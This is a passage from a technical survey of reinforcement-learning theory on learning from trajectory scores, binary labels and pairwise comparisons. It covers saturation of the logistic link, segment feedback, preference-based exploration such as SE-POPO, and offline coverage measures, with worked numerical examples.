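Their algorithm also explores by adding correlated noise to the estimated rewards, with two changes. First, Cassel and colleagues use much wider, symmetric limits on value estimates. Standard methods cut off estimates below 0 or above H so that errors can't build up during planning, but these cutoffs would disturb the correlations that make the noise on u and v cancel. Second, they make several noisy draws, plan for each, and follow the plan with the highest estimated value. A single draw overestimates the best policy's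 value only some of the time, which makes the analysis difficult. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of K, so the extra computation is small.

The guarantee is polynomial but weak in practice. With five features and ten steps, the bound on average loss per episode falls to 1 only after about 31 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### One yes or no per episode

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) reduces the score to a single label, success or failure. The probability of success is a logistic function of the trajectory's hidden score. This label is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry comparison with a trajectory whose score is always 0.

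Their regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes and is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, steps and features. It also includes a factor that becomes large when the hidden scores can make success or failure nearly certain.

Chatterji and colleagues' learner maximizes the probability of success, not the expected score, which makes planning harder. Suppose that, just before the last step, the learner can either keep its current score or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability:

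| Score so far | Chance of success if it keeps the score | Chance of success if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% | 74% |
| −2 | 12% | 26% |

The gamble doesn't change the expected score, but the learner should take it only when behind. The best action therefore depends on the score so far as well as the current state, and the best policy may need to remember the whole trajectory. For this reason, Chatterji and colleagues' main algorithm may be impossible to run efficiently. They give an efficient version for scores that are sums over steps, but it also assumes that the learner can explore every feature, and its regret grows faster with the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using binary labels to estimate the reward and then maximizing its expected total, which doesn't require remembering the trajectory.

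### Statistical and computational difficulty

For tabular problems with known transitions, efficient computation no longer requires a worse regret rate. The older approach, running a general linear bandit algorithm over all policies, gives a regret bound of H²S√(AK) and has no known efficient implementation. Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm improves the bound by a factor of √S, and its updates use a simple formula. The remaining disadvantage of learning from totals is statistical, because a total contains less information than the separate losses.

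Worst-case bounds can also overstate the difficulty. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes if the losses come from a fixed distribution and each state has one clearly best action. If the losses change arbitrarily, its regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes. Lower bounds match both rates when the transitions are known.

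Efficient algorithms also exist when the transitions are unknown, but nobody knows how much of the remaining gap between upper and lower bounds reflects real difficulty caused by the missing per-step rewards. All these polynomial guarantees depend on the reward being tabular or linear, which lets the learner combine totals from different trajectories. For some richer classes of rewards, as in the two-step problems of Chen, Jia and colleagues, the learner needs exponentially many trajectories.

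## Why yes-or-no feedback weakens as trajectories get longer

Longer episodes increase a learner's regret only polynomially when it receives numeric totals and the reward is tabular or linear, but the increase can be exponential when it receives yes-or-no answers. Totals can differ more over longer trajectories, and when two totals are very different, the judge almost always picks the trajectory with the higher one. The learner then finds out which trajectory is better but almost nothing about how much better it is, a problem theorists call saturation.

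### How flat the logistic curve gets

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope of the link function at a reward difference x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which works out to

1/(e^x + e^(−x) + 2).

The table shows how quickly this shrinks. Its last column gives the number of independent answers needed to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5.

| Difference in total reward | Chance that the better trajectory wins | Slope | Answers needed |
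|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, ten steps are enough for a difference of 10.

Proofs use the slope to convert an error in a preference probability into an error in reward. If the slope is never less than α, an error of δ in the probability can mean an error of up to δ/α in the reward. To get the reward right to within ε, the learner therefore needs to estimate the probability to within αε. By standard bounds, this takes about 1/(α²ε²) answers, which is why the query bound for the P2R interface includes 1/α². At a reward difference of 10, 1/α² is about 5 × 10⁸.

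That factor is larger than it needs to be, because the standard bounds allow for more variation than nearly certain answers have. The numbers in the table therefore grow only as 1/α, which is about 22,000 at a difference of 10. But this slower growth requires a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the judge also answers at random 10% of the time, as in Christiano and colleagues' model, the last entry in the table rises from 88,000 to about 110 million, because careless mistakes hide the rare informative mistakes.

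### Cutting the episode into segments

One remedy is to ask about shorter stretches of behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du and colleagues cut each episode of H steps into m equal segments. After each segment, the learner receives either the segment's total reward plus noise or a yes-or-no rating. The probability of a yes is σ applied to that total, without the noise. Each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max, so a segment's total can be as large as H·r_max/m.

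For binary labels, their algorithm SegBiTS has a regret bound that grows as √K over K episodes, multiplied by exp(H·r_max/(2m)) and some polynomial factors. They also prove a lower bound with almost the same exponential. Liu and colleagues extend both results to rewards that are linear in d features. Their lower bound, for large enough K, grows as

exp(H·r_max/(2m)) · d√(mK).

Therefore, no algorithm can avoid the exponential term with this kind of feedback. The table gives its size for H = 100 and r_max = 0.5.

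| Segments (m) | Largest segment total | exp(H·r_max/(2m)) | Same factor times √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 39 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 13 |

Going from one segment to ten reduces the lower bound by a factor of almost two billion. Going from 50 segments to 100 raises the bound slightly, because each label then covers a smaller part of any difference between two policies.

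The lower bound in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* comes from a simple problem. A good first action leads to a state that gives a reward of r_max at every step, and a bad one leads to a state that gives slightly less. Suppose the two trajectories have total rewards of 50 and 49.5. With one label per trajectory, the learner would in practice see only thumbs up, because the better trajectory gets a thumbs down about once in 5 × 10²¹ episodes and the worse one about once in 3 × 10²¹.

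Numeric sums don't saturate. If each step's reward has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the difference of 0.5 equals two standard errors with about 3,200 sums from each action. The best possible regret with sums is the same for any m, apart from logarithmic factors.

Du and colleagues tested binary labels and sums with 1 to 100 segments, using the same H and r_max as in the table. Regret rose steeply under binary labels as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1, in a problem with nine states and 30,000 episodes. It hardly changed under sums, though that test used a smaller problem and 1,000 episodes.

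In the binary experiment, regret changes in the predicted direction, but the results can't confirm the exponential rate. A learner can lose at most 100 per episode, or 3 million in total, so a factor of 10¹⁰ could never appear. SegBiTS also sets its exploration noise according to the smallest slope that could occur. With one segment, this noise barely shrinks in 30,000 episodes, whatever the labels are, so some of the measured regret is due to the algorithm rather than the feedback.

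Liu and colleagues also let the learner decide where to cut each trajectory after seeing it. In their regret bound, each segment contributes the inverse of the slope at its largest possible total, so the longest segment dominates and equal segments give the best bound. With r_max = 0.5, two segments of 50 steps together contribute about 1.4 × 10¹¹, while segments of 10 and 90 steps contribute about 3.5 × 10¹⁹.

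Shorter segments mean more questions, and the judge has to rate each segment by the reward earned within it, not by where it leads.

### Choosing what to compare against

A thumbs up or down amounts to comparing a trajectory with one worth zero, but a learner that asks for comparisons can pair trajectories of similar value. If the judge compared the trajectories worth 50 and 49.5, it would pick the better one 62% of the time, and the learner could identify the better one after a few hundred answers. The lower bound for binary labels therefore doesn't apply to comparisons.

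P2R doesn't take advantage of this, because it keeps the same random reference trajectory throughout. As the learner improves, its trajectories get further from the reference, and it learns less from each answer.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* presents an algorithm, SE-POPO, that keeps improving the opponent that new responses are compared against. The paper treats a language model's whole response as one action, and R_max is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses. Suppose the original model's responses are worth 0, and two candidates are worth 8 and 10. Against the original model, the candidates win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, rates that are almost impossible to tell apart. Against an opponent worth 8, they win 50% and 88% of the time.

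SE-POPO works in stages:

1. Use the original model as the first opponent.
2. In each round, draw a prompt, generate one response from the current model and one from the opponent, and ask the judge which is better.
3. Refit the current model to the answers from this stage, with a bonus for candidate models that would win often against the opponent if their implied rewards were correct. The bonus encourages exploration.
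4. After T rounds, make a random mixture of the stage's models the new opponent.
5. Repeat for about R_max stages and return the last mixture.

Within a stage, the proof involves only win rates. It shows that the new model's win rate against the opponent is close to the best possible, with a gap that shrinks as √(d/T), where d is the number of features that describe the preferences. The slope doesn't matter here because the proof doesn't convert win rates into rewards until later.

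If the opponent is far below the best response, the best possible win rate is nearly 100%, so the new model must also win nearly always, which requires it to be substantially better than the opponent. For example, a response that wins 90% of the time has a reward advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2. The proof relies on a gain of about 1 per stage, so after about R_max stages the opponent is usually within 1 of the best response.

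The proof converts win rates into rewards only after this step. If a response's advantage over the opponent is at most 1, the gap between its reward and the best response's is at most 20·R_max times the gap between their win rates. The conversion factor now grows linearly with R_max instead of exponentially.

The number of comparisons needed grows as d·R_max⁷/ε², times a factor logarithmic in the number of candidate rewards. The table compares R_max⁷ with e^(2R_max), which is approximately 1/α² when R_max is large.

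| R_max | R_max⁷ | e^(2R_max) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 490 million |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The theorem also assumes that the preference probabilities are linear in the d features. Bradley–Terry probabilities usually aren't, even when the reward is linear, so d may be much larger than the number of features needed for the reward. An appendix replaces this assumption with a more general measure of complexity.

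The paper's main experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. On new prompts from the same source, the model trained with SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% with an earlier exploration bonus and 72.4% with no bonus. All three methods drew both responses from the latest model, so the experiment tested the bonus but not the staged opponents.

A separate experiment varied the opponent. One version drew both responses from the latest model, and the other drew one from the initial model. Between the second and third rounds, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 in the first version, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 in the second. (The paper's table appears to swap the two third-round figures; its main results give −0.02 for the first version.) Win rates against the initial model differed much less, at 91% and 89%. Saturation predicts this, since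 a model that already beats a weak opponent can improve a lot without winning much more often.

### Comparing the best with the best

Two papers from September 2026 also study single decisions in which the learner picks both options. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed and colleagues) proposes GINOP, which picks the pair that maximizes the sum of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) proposes SI-CDB, which first picks the option that looks best, then an opponent that also looks good but whose difference from the first option is uncertain.

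Both regret measures count the reward lost on both options. If the two losses add up to R, the options' rewards differ by at most R. As regret falls, the learner therefore compares options of nearly equal value, where the slope is close to its maximum of 1/4. This need not happen if the learner only has to choose one good option per round, since it could keep comparing the best option with a terrible one.

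For rewards that are linear in d features, the main term of GINOP's bound is about 2d√T over T rounds, which grows at the same rate as the known lower bound. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. Preferences can even be better than absolute yes-or-no labels. When the best options all have high rewards, nearly all their absolute labels are yes, but comparing two of them is still informative.

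The exponential remains in a second term, κd³, where κ is the inverse of the smallest slope. This term grows at most logarithmically with T, so it eventually becomes negligible. But if rewards range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000. With ten features, the second term is about 22 million, and the main term exceeds it only after about a trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. GINOP did better than earlier methods in simulations of 2,000 rounds, but its bound is too large to explain this result. SI-CDB's second term is even larger because it contains the square of the inverse slope.

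SE-POPO's guarantee has no such exponential term. Zhang and colleagues write that the algorithm avoids it by measuring regret in win rates instead of rewards. It does this within each stage, but the final theorem bounds the reward of the finished model. However, the theorem doesn't show that the reward lost during training grows only as √T, the rate at which the main terms in the GINOP and SI-CDB bounds grow.

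### Whether the exponential is unavoidable

Jia and colleagues give bounds for recorded comparisons that grow exponentially with the reward range, and they call this growth "a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley-Terry model." SE-POPO also learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons, but its bound doesn't have this exponential dependence. The two results concern different problems, so they don't contradict each other.

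| Result | Feedback | Who chooses the opponent | Decisions per episode | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*; Liu and colleagues | Absolute yes or no | Nobody: it is fixed at zero | Many | Unavoidable |
| Jia and colleagues | Recorded comparisons | The policy that produced the records | Many | In the upper bound |
| SE-POPO | New comparisons | The learner | One | None |
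| GINOP and SI-CDB | New comparisons | The learner | One | Only in a lower-order term |

Jia and colleagues support their claim about recorded data by pointing out that the exponential appears throughout the literature. But it appears there in upper bounds, which don't show that it is necessary. It is necessary if every recorded pair compares a good trajectory with a very bad one, because those comparisons are then the only evidence of which good trajectory is best. In their model, however, both trajectories in a pair come from the same policy. If a tenth of that policy's trajectories are good, about one pair in a hundred contains two good ones. Such pairs are informative if their total rewards are close, however bad the other trajectories are. The exponential may therefore overstate the difficulty unless good trajectories are very rare.

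SE-POPO's guarantee doesn't cover tasks with many steps, and its paper lists token-by-token generation as future work. If the environment is random, two runs of the same policy can have very different total rewards. Suppose each of 100 steps gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 7, so the outcome of many comparisons is nearly certain even when the policies are equally good. But some pairs end up close by chance, and the average slope of the logistic curve is about 0.056. That is less than a quarter of the maximum, but far more than the slope of about 10⁻⁴³ at a difference of 100.

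This suggests that a well-matched opponent would also help in long tasks, with a loss from randomness that grows roughly as √H in this example. Wu and Sun's algorithm already uses the previous policy as such an opponent, but its regret bound still depends on the smallest slope.

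## Learning from recorded trajectories and what coverage they need

A learner that works from recorded trajectories can't choose to compare good trajectories with each other, so its success depends on how well the records cover the behavior of the policy it is trying to find. Theorists measure this coverage in two ways, which can differ by a factor of a million on a task with only twenty steps. For years, the larger measure seemed to be the relevant one for feedback on whole trajectories.

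### Two measures of coverage

Call the policy that produced the records the data policy, μ, and the policy the learner wants to match the target policy, π. The target is usually the best policy. State–action concentrability is

C_sa = the largest value of d^π(s, a) / d^μ(s, a),

where d^π(s, a) is the probability that π reaches state s at a given step and takes action a there. The maximum runs over all steps, states and actions. Trajectory concentrability, C_traj, is the largest value of the same ratio for complete trajectories, d^π(τ) / d^μ(τ).

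For example, a chain might have H steps, with one state per step and two actions, left and right. The data policy picks left or right independently at each step with equal probability, and the target policy always goes left. At each step, the target policy is twice as likely as the data policy to go left, so C_sa = 2. The target policy always produces the all-left trajectory, while the data policy produces it with probability 1/2^H, so C_traj = 2^H. With twenty steps, about half of the records contain the target's action at any given step, but only about one in a million contains all twenty.

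C_sa is never larger than C_traj, because the probability of passing through a state–action pair is a sum over the trajectories that contain it. A ratio of two such sums can't exceed the largest ratio between their matching terms.

With per-step rewards, a small C_sa is enough, because the learner can estimate the reward of each state-action pair from any recorded trajectories that contain it, regardless of what else happened in them.

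### The argument for covering whole trajectories

Trajectory scores don't allow this, because fitting rewards to totals only ensures that the errors have a small sum on the recorded trajectories. The learner might overestimate one step's reward by 5 and underestimate another's by 5. If the target policy takes the first step without the second, its estimated value is wrong by 5. The obvious protection is to require the records to contain the target policy's own trajectories.

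Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for general classes of rewards. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, learns from recorded comparisons in two stages:

1. Keep every candidate reward that makes the recorded answers nearly as likely as the best-fitting candidate does.
2. For each policy, find the remaining candidate under which it looks worst, and choose the policy whose worst case is best.

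The second stage uses pessimism, a standard precaution in offline learning. The algorithm avoids policies that stray far from the records because they score poorly under at least one of the remaining rewards. Since comparisons only reveal differences in reward, FREEHAND measures each policy against a reference. If the reference is the policy that produced the records, the policy FREEHAND returns is, with high probability, at least as good.

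The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows as C/(α²ε²), where α is the smallest slope of the link function and C is a coverage coefficient that depends on the class of rewards. If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, C can be as large as C_traj. It can be much smaller if the reward has more structure, such as being linear in known features.

Zhan and colleagues also proved two lower bounds and concluded that trajectory coverage is essential unless one makes further assumptions, such as about the structure of the reward. Others have repeated this conclusion without the qualification. For example, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the lower bound as showing that offline learning from preferences is strictly harder than offline learning from per-step rewards.

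### Why errors can't hide behind each other

In the same year, Jia and colleagues proved that state–action coverage is enough for trajectory scores, if the reward is a sum over steps and the records come from a single Markov policy, meaning one that chooses actions by looking only at the current state. Their main tool is the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Let f(s, a) be the error in the learned reward for one step, and f(τ) the total error on a trajectory. Up to a constant, the lemma gives

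average of |f(τ)| under π ≤ √(H³ · C_sa · average of f(τ)² under μ).

So if the learned totals are accurate on the records, they are also fairly accurate on the target policy's trajectories, even if the records contain none of those trajectories.

The proof uses the Markov property to limit how errors can cancel. Suppose the records often visit a state s in the middle of the task. Half of the routes into s carry a total error of +3 and the other half −3. For the errors to cancel, every +3 route into s would have to be followed by a −3 route out of it, and every −3 route by a +3 one. But the environment and the data policy depend only on the current state, so what happens after s is independent of the route into it. A quarter of the records through s would then have a total error of +6 and another quarter −6, and these errors would have shown up when the learner fitted the totals.

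An error can go undetected only if it is nearly the same on every route into s, say +3, and nearly the opposite, about −3, on every route out. Such errors cancel when any route in is joined to any route out, including in combinations that only the target policy uses. They amount to potential-based shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing any trajectory's total.

Jia and colleagues call a state good if the errors before and after it both vary little. Bad states must be rare in the records, and the target policy reaches them at most C_sa times as often as the data policy does. Adding up this risk over H steps introduces a factor polynomial in H. If a trajectory passes only through good states, the partial errors are constrained at each step, so the total error must be small.

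Suppose that on the coin-toss chain, the learned reward is 0.1 too high for left and 0.1 too low for right at each of the twenty steps. On the recorded trajectories these errors partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about 0.45. On the all-left trajectory they add up to 2. The squared error there is therefore 20 times the average on recorded trajectories, a factor of H, while C_traj would have allowed a factor of a million.

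Ren and Xie use a sharper version of the lemma, which they credit to 2025 work by Yuan and coauthors. This version bounds the square of the average error under the target policy and replaces H³·C_sa with H·C_sa. For twenty steps and C_sa = 2, the new factor is 40, only twice what the example produces.

### Turning totals into step rewards

The lemma justifies a simple way to use trajectory scores with any offline algorithm that expects per-step rewards:

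1. Split the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step rewards whose totals best fit the recorded scores, by least squares.
3. On the second half, discard the scores and label every step with its fitted reward.
4. Run the offline algorithm on the labeled half.

Jia and colleagues show that the resulting policy falls short of the algorithm's usual guarantee by at most about H^1.5·√(C_sa·ln|R|/n), where n is the number of trajectories and |R| the number of candidate rewards. They scale rewards so that each trajectory's total is between 0 and 1. If each step can earn up to 1, as in most of the other results here, this bound is H times as large, and the number of trajectories needed grows as H⁵·C_sa/ε².

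C_sa in this bound has to account for every policy the algorithm might return, not only the best one. The fitted rewards are fixed before the algorithm runs, so it could return a policy that looks good only because those rewards are wrong. An appendix describes a pessimistic method that avoids this problem by using a separate reward model for each policy. The recorded trajectories then only have to cover the best policy.

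Learning from comparisons changes only the second step, where the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model instead of by least squares. The coverage requirement stays the same, but the bound gains a factor exponential in the range of the totals.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. The extension requires deterministic transitions and assumes that no candidate policy makes a trajectory more than exp(V/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. Here V is the largest possible total reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The theorem removes trajectory concentrability, C_traj, as a factor in the number of comparisons needed, but it doesn't cover cases where C_traj is unlimited, because the assumption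 itself limits C_traj.

The distinction disappears for a language model that generates one token at a time. The state contains all the text so far, so the last state identifies the whole trajectory.

### Records that conceal the better policy

The result of Jia and colleagues seems to contradict the lower bounds of Zhan and colleagues. Only one of those bounds relies on rewards that aren't sums over steps, which FREEHAND allows. The bound that rules out state–action coverage uses ordinary step rewards, and the apparent contradiction arises from its records.

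Only the last two steps of that example matter. There is only one state, and the learner chooses A or B at each of them. The records contain two kinds of trajectory, A–B and B–A. Two reward functions are possible. One gives 1 for A and 0 for B at each step, and the other does the reverse.

| Trajectory | In the records? | Total under the first reward | Total under the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
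| A–B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| B–A | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A–A | No | 2 | 0 |
| B–B | No | 0 | 2 |

Every recorded trajectory has a total of 1 under both rewards, so the judge is equally likely to prefer either trajectory in a pair, and even unlimited records wouldn't show which reward is the true one. Whatever policy the learner picks, its losses under the two rewards add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 under one of them. Yet if A–B and B–A are equally common, each action appears in half of the records at each step, and C_sa is only 2.

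The difficulty in this example comes from getting feedback only on whole trajectories, not from comparing them. Exact trajectory scores would all equal 1, so they would reveal as little as comparisons do. With per-step rewards, a single trajectory would be enough. Feedback on whole trajectories is therefore weaker here than feedback on steps, by an unlimited amount.

But no single Markov policy could have produced these records. A policy that depends only on the current state and chooses A half the time at each step would produce A–A in a quarter of the records and B–B in another quarter, and those trajectories would reveal the answer. The records could come from a policy that also depends on its previous action, or from pooling two deterministic policies. The errors of +1 and −1 then cancel in every record, which the independence argument rules out for a single Markov policy.

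Adding the previous action to the state would make the data policy Markov, but C_sa would then be infinite because the records contain no example of choosing A after A.

The second lower bound does use a reward that isn't a sum. A trajectory that takes action A at every step earns slightly more or slightly less than 1/2, and every other trajectory earns exactly 1/2. The records contain the all-A trajectory with frequency 1/C, where C is the trajectory concentrability, and the all-B trajectory otherwise. The theorem shows that the learner needs about C/ε² comparisons. But action A also has frequency 1/C at each step, so C_sa equals C too, and the example can't show which of the two coefficients matters.

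Trajectory coverage can still be necessary when the reward isn't a sum, for example if there is a bonus for one exact sequence of actions. If the reward is a sum, whether trajectory coverage is necessary depends on where the records came from. This matters in practice because datasets often mix the work of several people or several versions of a policy. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, for instance, the policy that produced the clips kept changing during training.

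Pooling is harmless if one of the policies in the mix covers the target by itself. If that policy produced a tenth of the records, the average squared error on its records is at most ten times the overall average, so we can apply the lemma using that policy alone. The A–B example doesn't meet this condition because neither policy covers A–A.

### The price in longer episodes

Polynomial factors in H can still be large, and Ren and Xie set out to find the right one. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits the rewards and improves the policy together instead of one after the other. It starts from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, then repeats two steps:

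1. Choose a reward model and a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come after each action. The choice minimizes a sum of three terms: how much the value function favors the current policy over the recorded actions, how far it is from being consistent with the reward model, and how badly the reward model fits the recorded scores.
2. Shift the policy toward actions with high estimated values, by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential of its value.

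The first of the three terms makes OPAC pessimistic. Among the explanations that fit the records well, OPAC favors one that gives the current policy a low value, so a policy can't benefit from actions whose value the records don't determine. After K rounds, OPAC picks one of its K policies at random and follows it for the whole episode.

With enough rounds, the loss is at most about H²·√(C_sa/n), where the coverage coefficient C_sa depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. This bound assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the class of value functions can express one step of planning under any candidate reward. About H⁴·C_sa/ε² trajectories are therefore enough to bring the loss down to ε.

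The table scales all the guarantees so that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. It omits constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. The guarantees for comparisons assume a Bradley–Terry judge.

| Method | Feedback | What the records must cover | Trajectories or pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND (Zhan and colleagues) | Comparisons | The target policy's whole trajectories, in the worst case | e^(2H)·C_traj/ε² |
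| Conversion (Jia and colleagues) | Exact totals | State–action pairs of every candidate policy | H⁵·C_sa/ε² |
| Conversion with comparisons | Comparisons | State–action pairs of every candidate policy | e^(4H)·H⁵·C_sa/ε² |
| OPAC (Ren and Xie) | Noisy totals | State–action pairs of the best policy | H⁴·C_sa/ε² |
| OPAC with comparisons | Comparisons | State–action pairs of the best policy | e^H·H⁴·C_sa/ε² |

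Ren and Xie use the coin-toss chain to prove their matching lower bound. At each step, one of the two actions earns (1 + Δ)/2 and the other earns (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner has to find out which action earns more. Each trajectory's score is either 0 or H, with probabilities that make the average score equal the true total reward. A binary record of success or failure behaves this way if the chance of success is proportional to the total reward.

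Each wrong action lowers the expected score by Δ, so a learner that guesses at random loses HΔ/2 on average. This loss is comparable to ε when Δ is about ε/H. Changing one step's action then changes the probability of the high score by Δ/H, or about ε/H². Detecting a change of that size takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

The upper and lower bounds match only if one ignores the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. This chain has 2^H candidates, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to H, so OPAC's full bound grows as H⁵. The chain doesn't require this extra factor of H, because a learner can reach H⁴/ε² by comparing the average scores of trajectories that went left and right at each step.

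### How much of the price is noise

Ren and Xie describe the extra factor of H, relative to the H³/ε² lower bound for per-step rewards, as a purely statistical effect of compressing H rewards into one label. But their label is also much noisier than a sum of step rewards needs to be. A rough calculation, separate from their proof, shows how much this extra noise matters.

The chain and the coin-toss records stay the same here, and only the labels change. Each step's reward is either 1 or 0, and its probability of being 1 equals its average. The learner sees every step's reward, only their sum, or only the all-or-nothing score. In each case, it compares the average label of trajectories that went left at a given step with the average label of those that went right. The true difference is Δ. The table shows how many trajectories are needed for this difference to equal two standard errors, where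 ε = HΔ is the loss from choosing wrongly at every step.

| Label | Standard deviation | Trajectories | For H = 10 and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step's reward | 1/2 | 4H²/ε² | 400 |
| Sum of the step rewards | √H/2 | 4H³/ε² | 4,000 |
| All-or-nothing score | H/2 | 4H⁴/ε² | 40,000 |

Summing the rewards makes learning harder by a factor of H, because the sum includes noise from the other steps. Making the score all or nothing adds another factor of H, even though the learner still sees one number with the same average. The ratios are the same in Cohen and colleagues' bandit games, but there the second factor came from shared noise.

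If the score were the exact total, as Jia and colleagues assume, about H trajectories would be enough however small ε was, because the learner could solve for the H unknowns by algebra.

With per-step rewards, this chain takes only about H²/ε² trajectories, so the H³/ε² lower bound for per-step rewards must come from a different, harder problem. If the labels were ordinary sums, the chain would take H³/ε², no more than the worst case for per-step rewards. The proof that whole-trajectory scores are harder in the worst case, with H⁴ instead of H³, therefore depends on the all-or-nothing label. Some other problem might show the same gap with less noise.

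### Comparisons on the same chain

To learn from recorded comparisons, OPAC changes only its loss, replacing the squared error on the scores with a logistic loss on the judge's answers. In Ren and Xie's model, the judge prefers one trajectory to another with probability σ(γ × the difference in total reward), where σ is the logistic function and γ describes how sharply the judge distinguishes totals. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

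This adds constants to the H⁴/ε² bound that depend on both H and γ. The main one multiplies the number of comparisons by about 44,000 when γ = 1 and H = 10. A smaller γ avoids the flat part of the logistic curve but also makes every answer closer to random. Even at the most favorable γ, about 2.4/H, the factor is about 4.5H², so the bound as stated grows at least as fast as H⁶.

Some of this growth probably arises because OPAC uses one weight for both the consistency of the value function and the fit to the judge's answers. Using a separate weight for each appears to bring the bound back to H⁴ when γ is close to 1/H.

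On the chain, comparisons can do much better than the general bound. Suppose the learner collects random pairs of trajectories and, for each step, looks at the pairs whose actions differ at that step. The trajectory with the better action wins with probability about 1/2 + γΔ/4. For the γΔ/4 margin to equal two standard errors, the learner needs about 32H²/(γ²ε²) pairs. With H = 10 and ε = 1, that is 3,200 pairs if γ = 1 and 320,000 if γ = 0.1.

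An ordinary Bradley–Terry judge is therefore much more useful here than the all-or-nothing score, which takes 40,000 trajectories. Its advantage also grows with H, because its errors don't get larger as trajectories get longer, and so the number of pairs grows only as H², the same rate as with per-step rewards. A judge with γ = 1/H becomes less precise in proportion to the length, and the number of pairs grows as H⁴. The chain also suits comparisons, because all its trajectories have similar totals and the answers never saturate. Still, the example shows that a comparison can be more informative than a numeric score if the score is noisy enough.

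### Comparing actions by where they lead

The judge could compare two actions in the same state instead of two trajectories. Zhan and colleagues study a judge who compares the total reward that would follow each action if the learner acted perfectly from then on. In the single-step comparisons of Wang and colleagues, the judge compares the actions' immediate rewards.

The learner fits these long-run differences by maximum likelihood and takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state. The records then have to cover the states the best policy visits and the actions available there, but not the policy's whole trajectories.

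Saturation is also less of a problem, because the slope of the link function now depends on how much a single choice can change the outcome, which is often far less than the range of totals. If the courier made a hundred deliveries in a day, two days' totals could differ by more than 100, but one wrong turn would still lower the total by only 1.

The guarantee requires that the best action usually beats the alternatives by a clear margin. If the margin never falls below a fixed amount, the number of comparisons needed grows only as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The guarantee also requires a judge who knows how to finish the task perfectly from any recorded state, which is often the knowledge the learner is meant to acquire.

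## Problems where trajectory-level feedback is exponentially worse

A learner that runs its own episodes doesn't need an existing dataset, but it still has to find the parts of the environment that matter. If a good dataset could in principle cover those parts, trajectory scores are nearly as useful as per-step rewards. Otherwise, having only trajectory scores can make a problem exponentially harder.

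### Environments that a dataset could cover

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability, C_cov, as the best state–action concentrability that any data distribution could achieve against all candidate policies at once:

C_cov = the minimum over μ of the largest d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where the largest value runs over all steps, state–action pairs and policies. Nobody needs to have such data, because coverability is a property of the environment.

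The courier's second step has four state–action pairs: front or back, door or locker. For each pair, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the best data would visit each a quarter of the time, and C_cov is 4. If the courier were always in one of two places with two actions, C_cov would still be 4 after twenty steps, even though there would be more than a million trajectories. If every sequence of choices led to a different place, C_cov would be over a million.

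Coverability never exceeds the number of state–action pairs and can be much smaller. If the courier saw camera images instead of place names, there might be millions of states, but coverability would depend on the number of underlying places. With per-step rewards, Xie and colleagues show that the GOLF algorithm has regret of about H√(C_cov·T·ln|F|) over T episodes, where |F| is the number of candidate value functions. GOLF doesn't require the best data distribution as an input.

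### Fitting rewards and values together

Chen and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee from trajectory scores. Their algorithm considers candidate step rewards R together with candidate value functions f. In each round, it does the following:

1. Choose the pair (f, R) with the best balance of three things: a high value at the start of the episode, consistency between f and R, and a good fit between R's totals and the observed scores. Consistency means that an action's value equals its reward plus the expected value of the next state.
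2. Take the policy that picks the action with the highest value under f.
3. For each h from 1 to H, run one episode that follows this policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. Add the trajectory and its score to the data.

At the end, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random.

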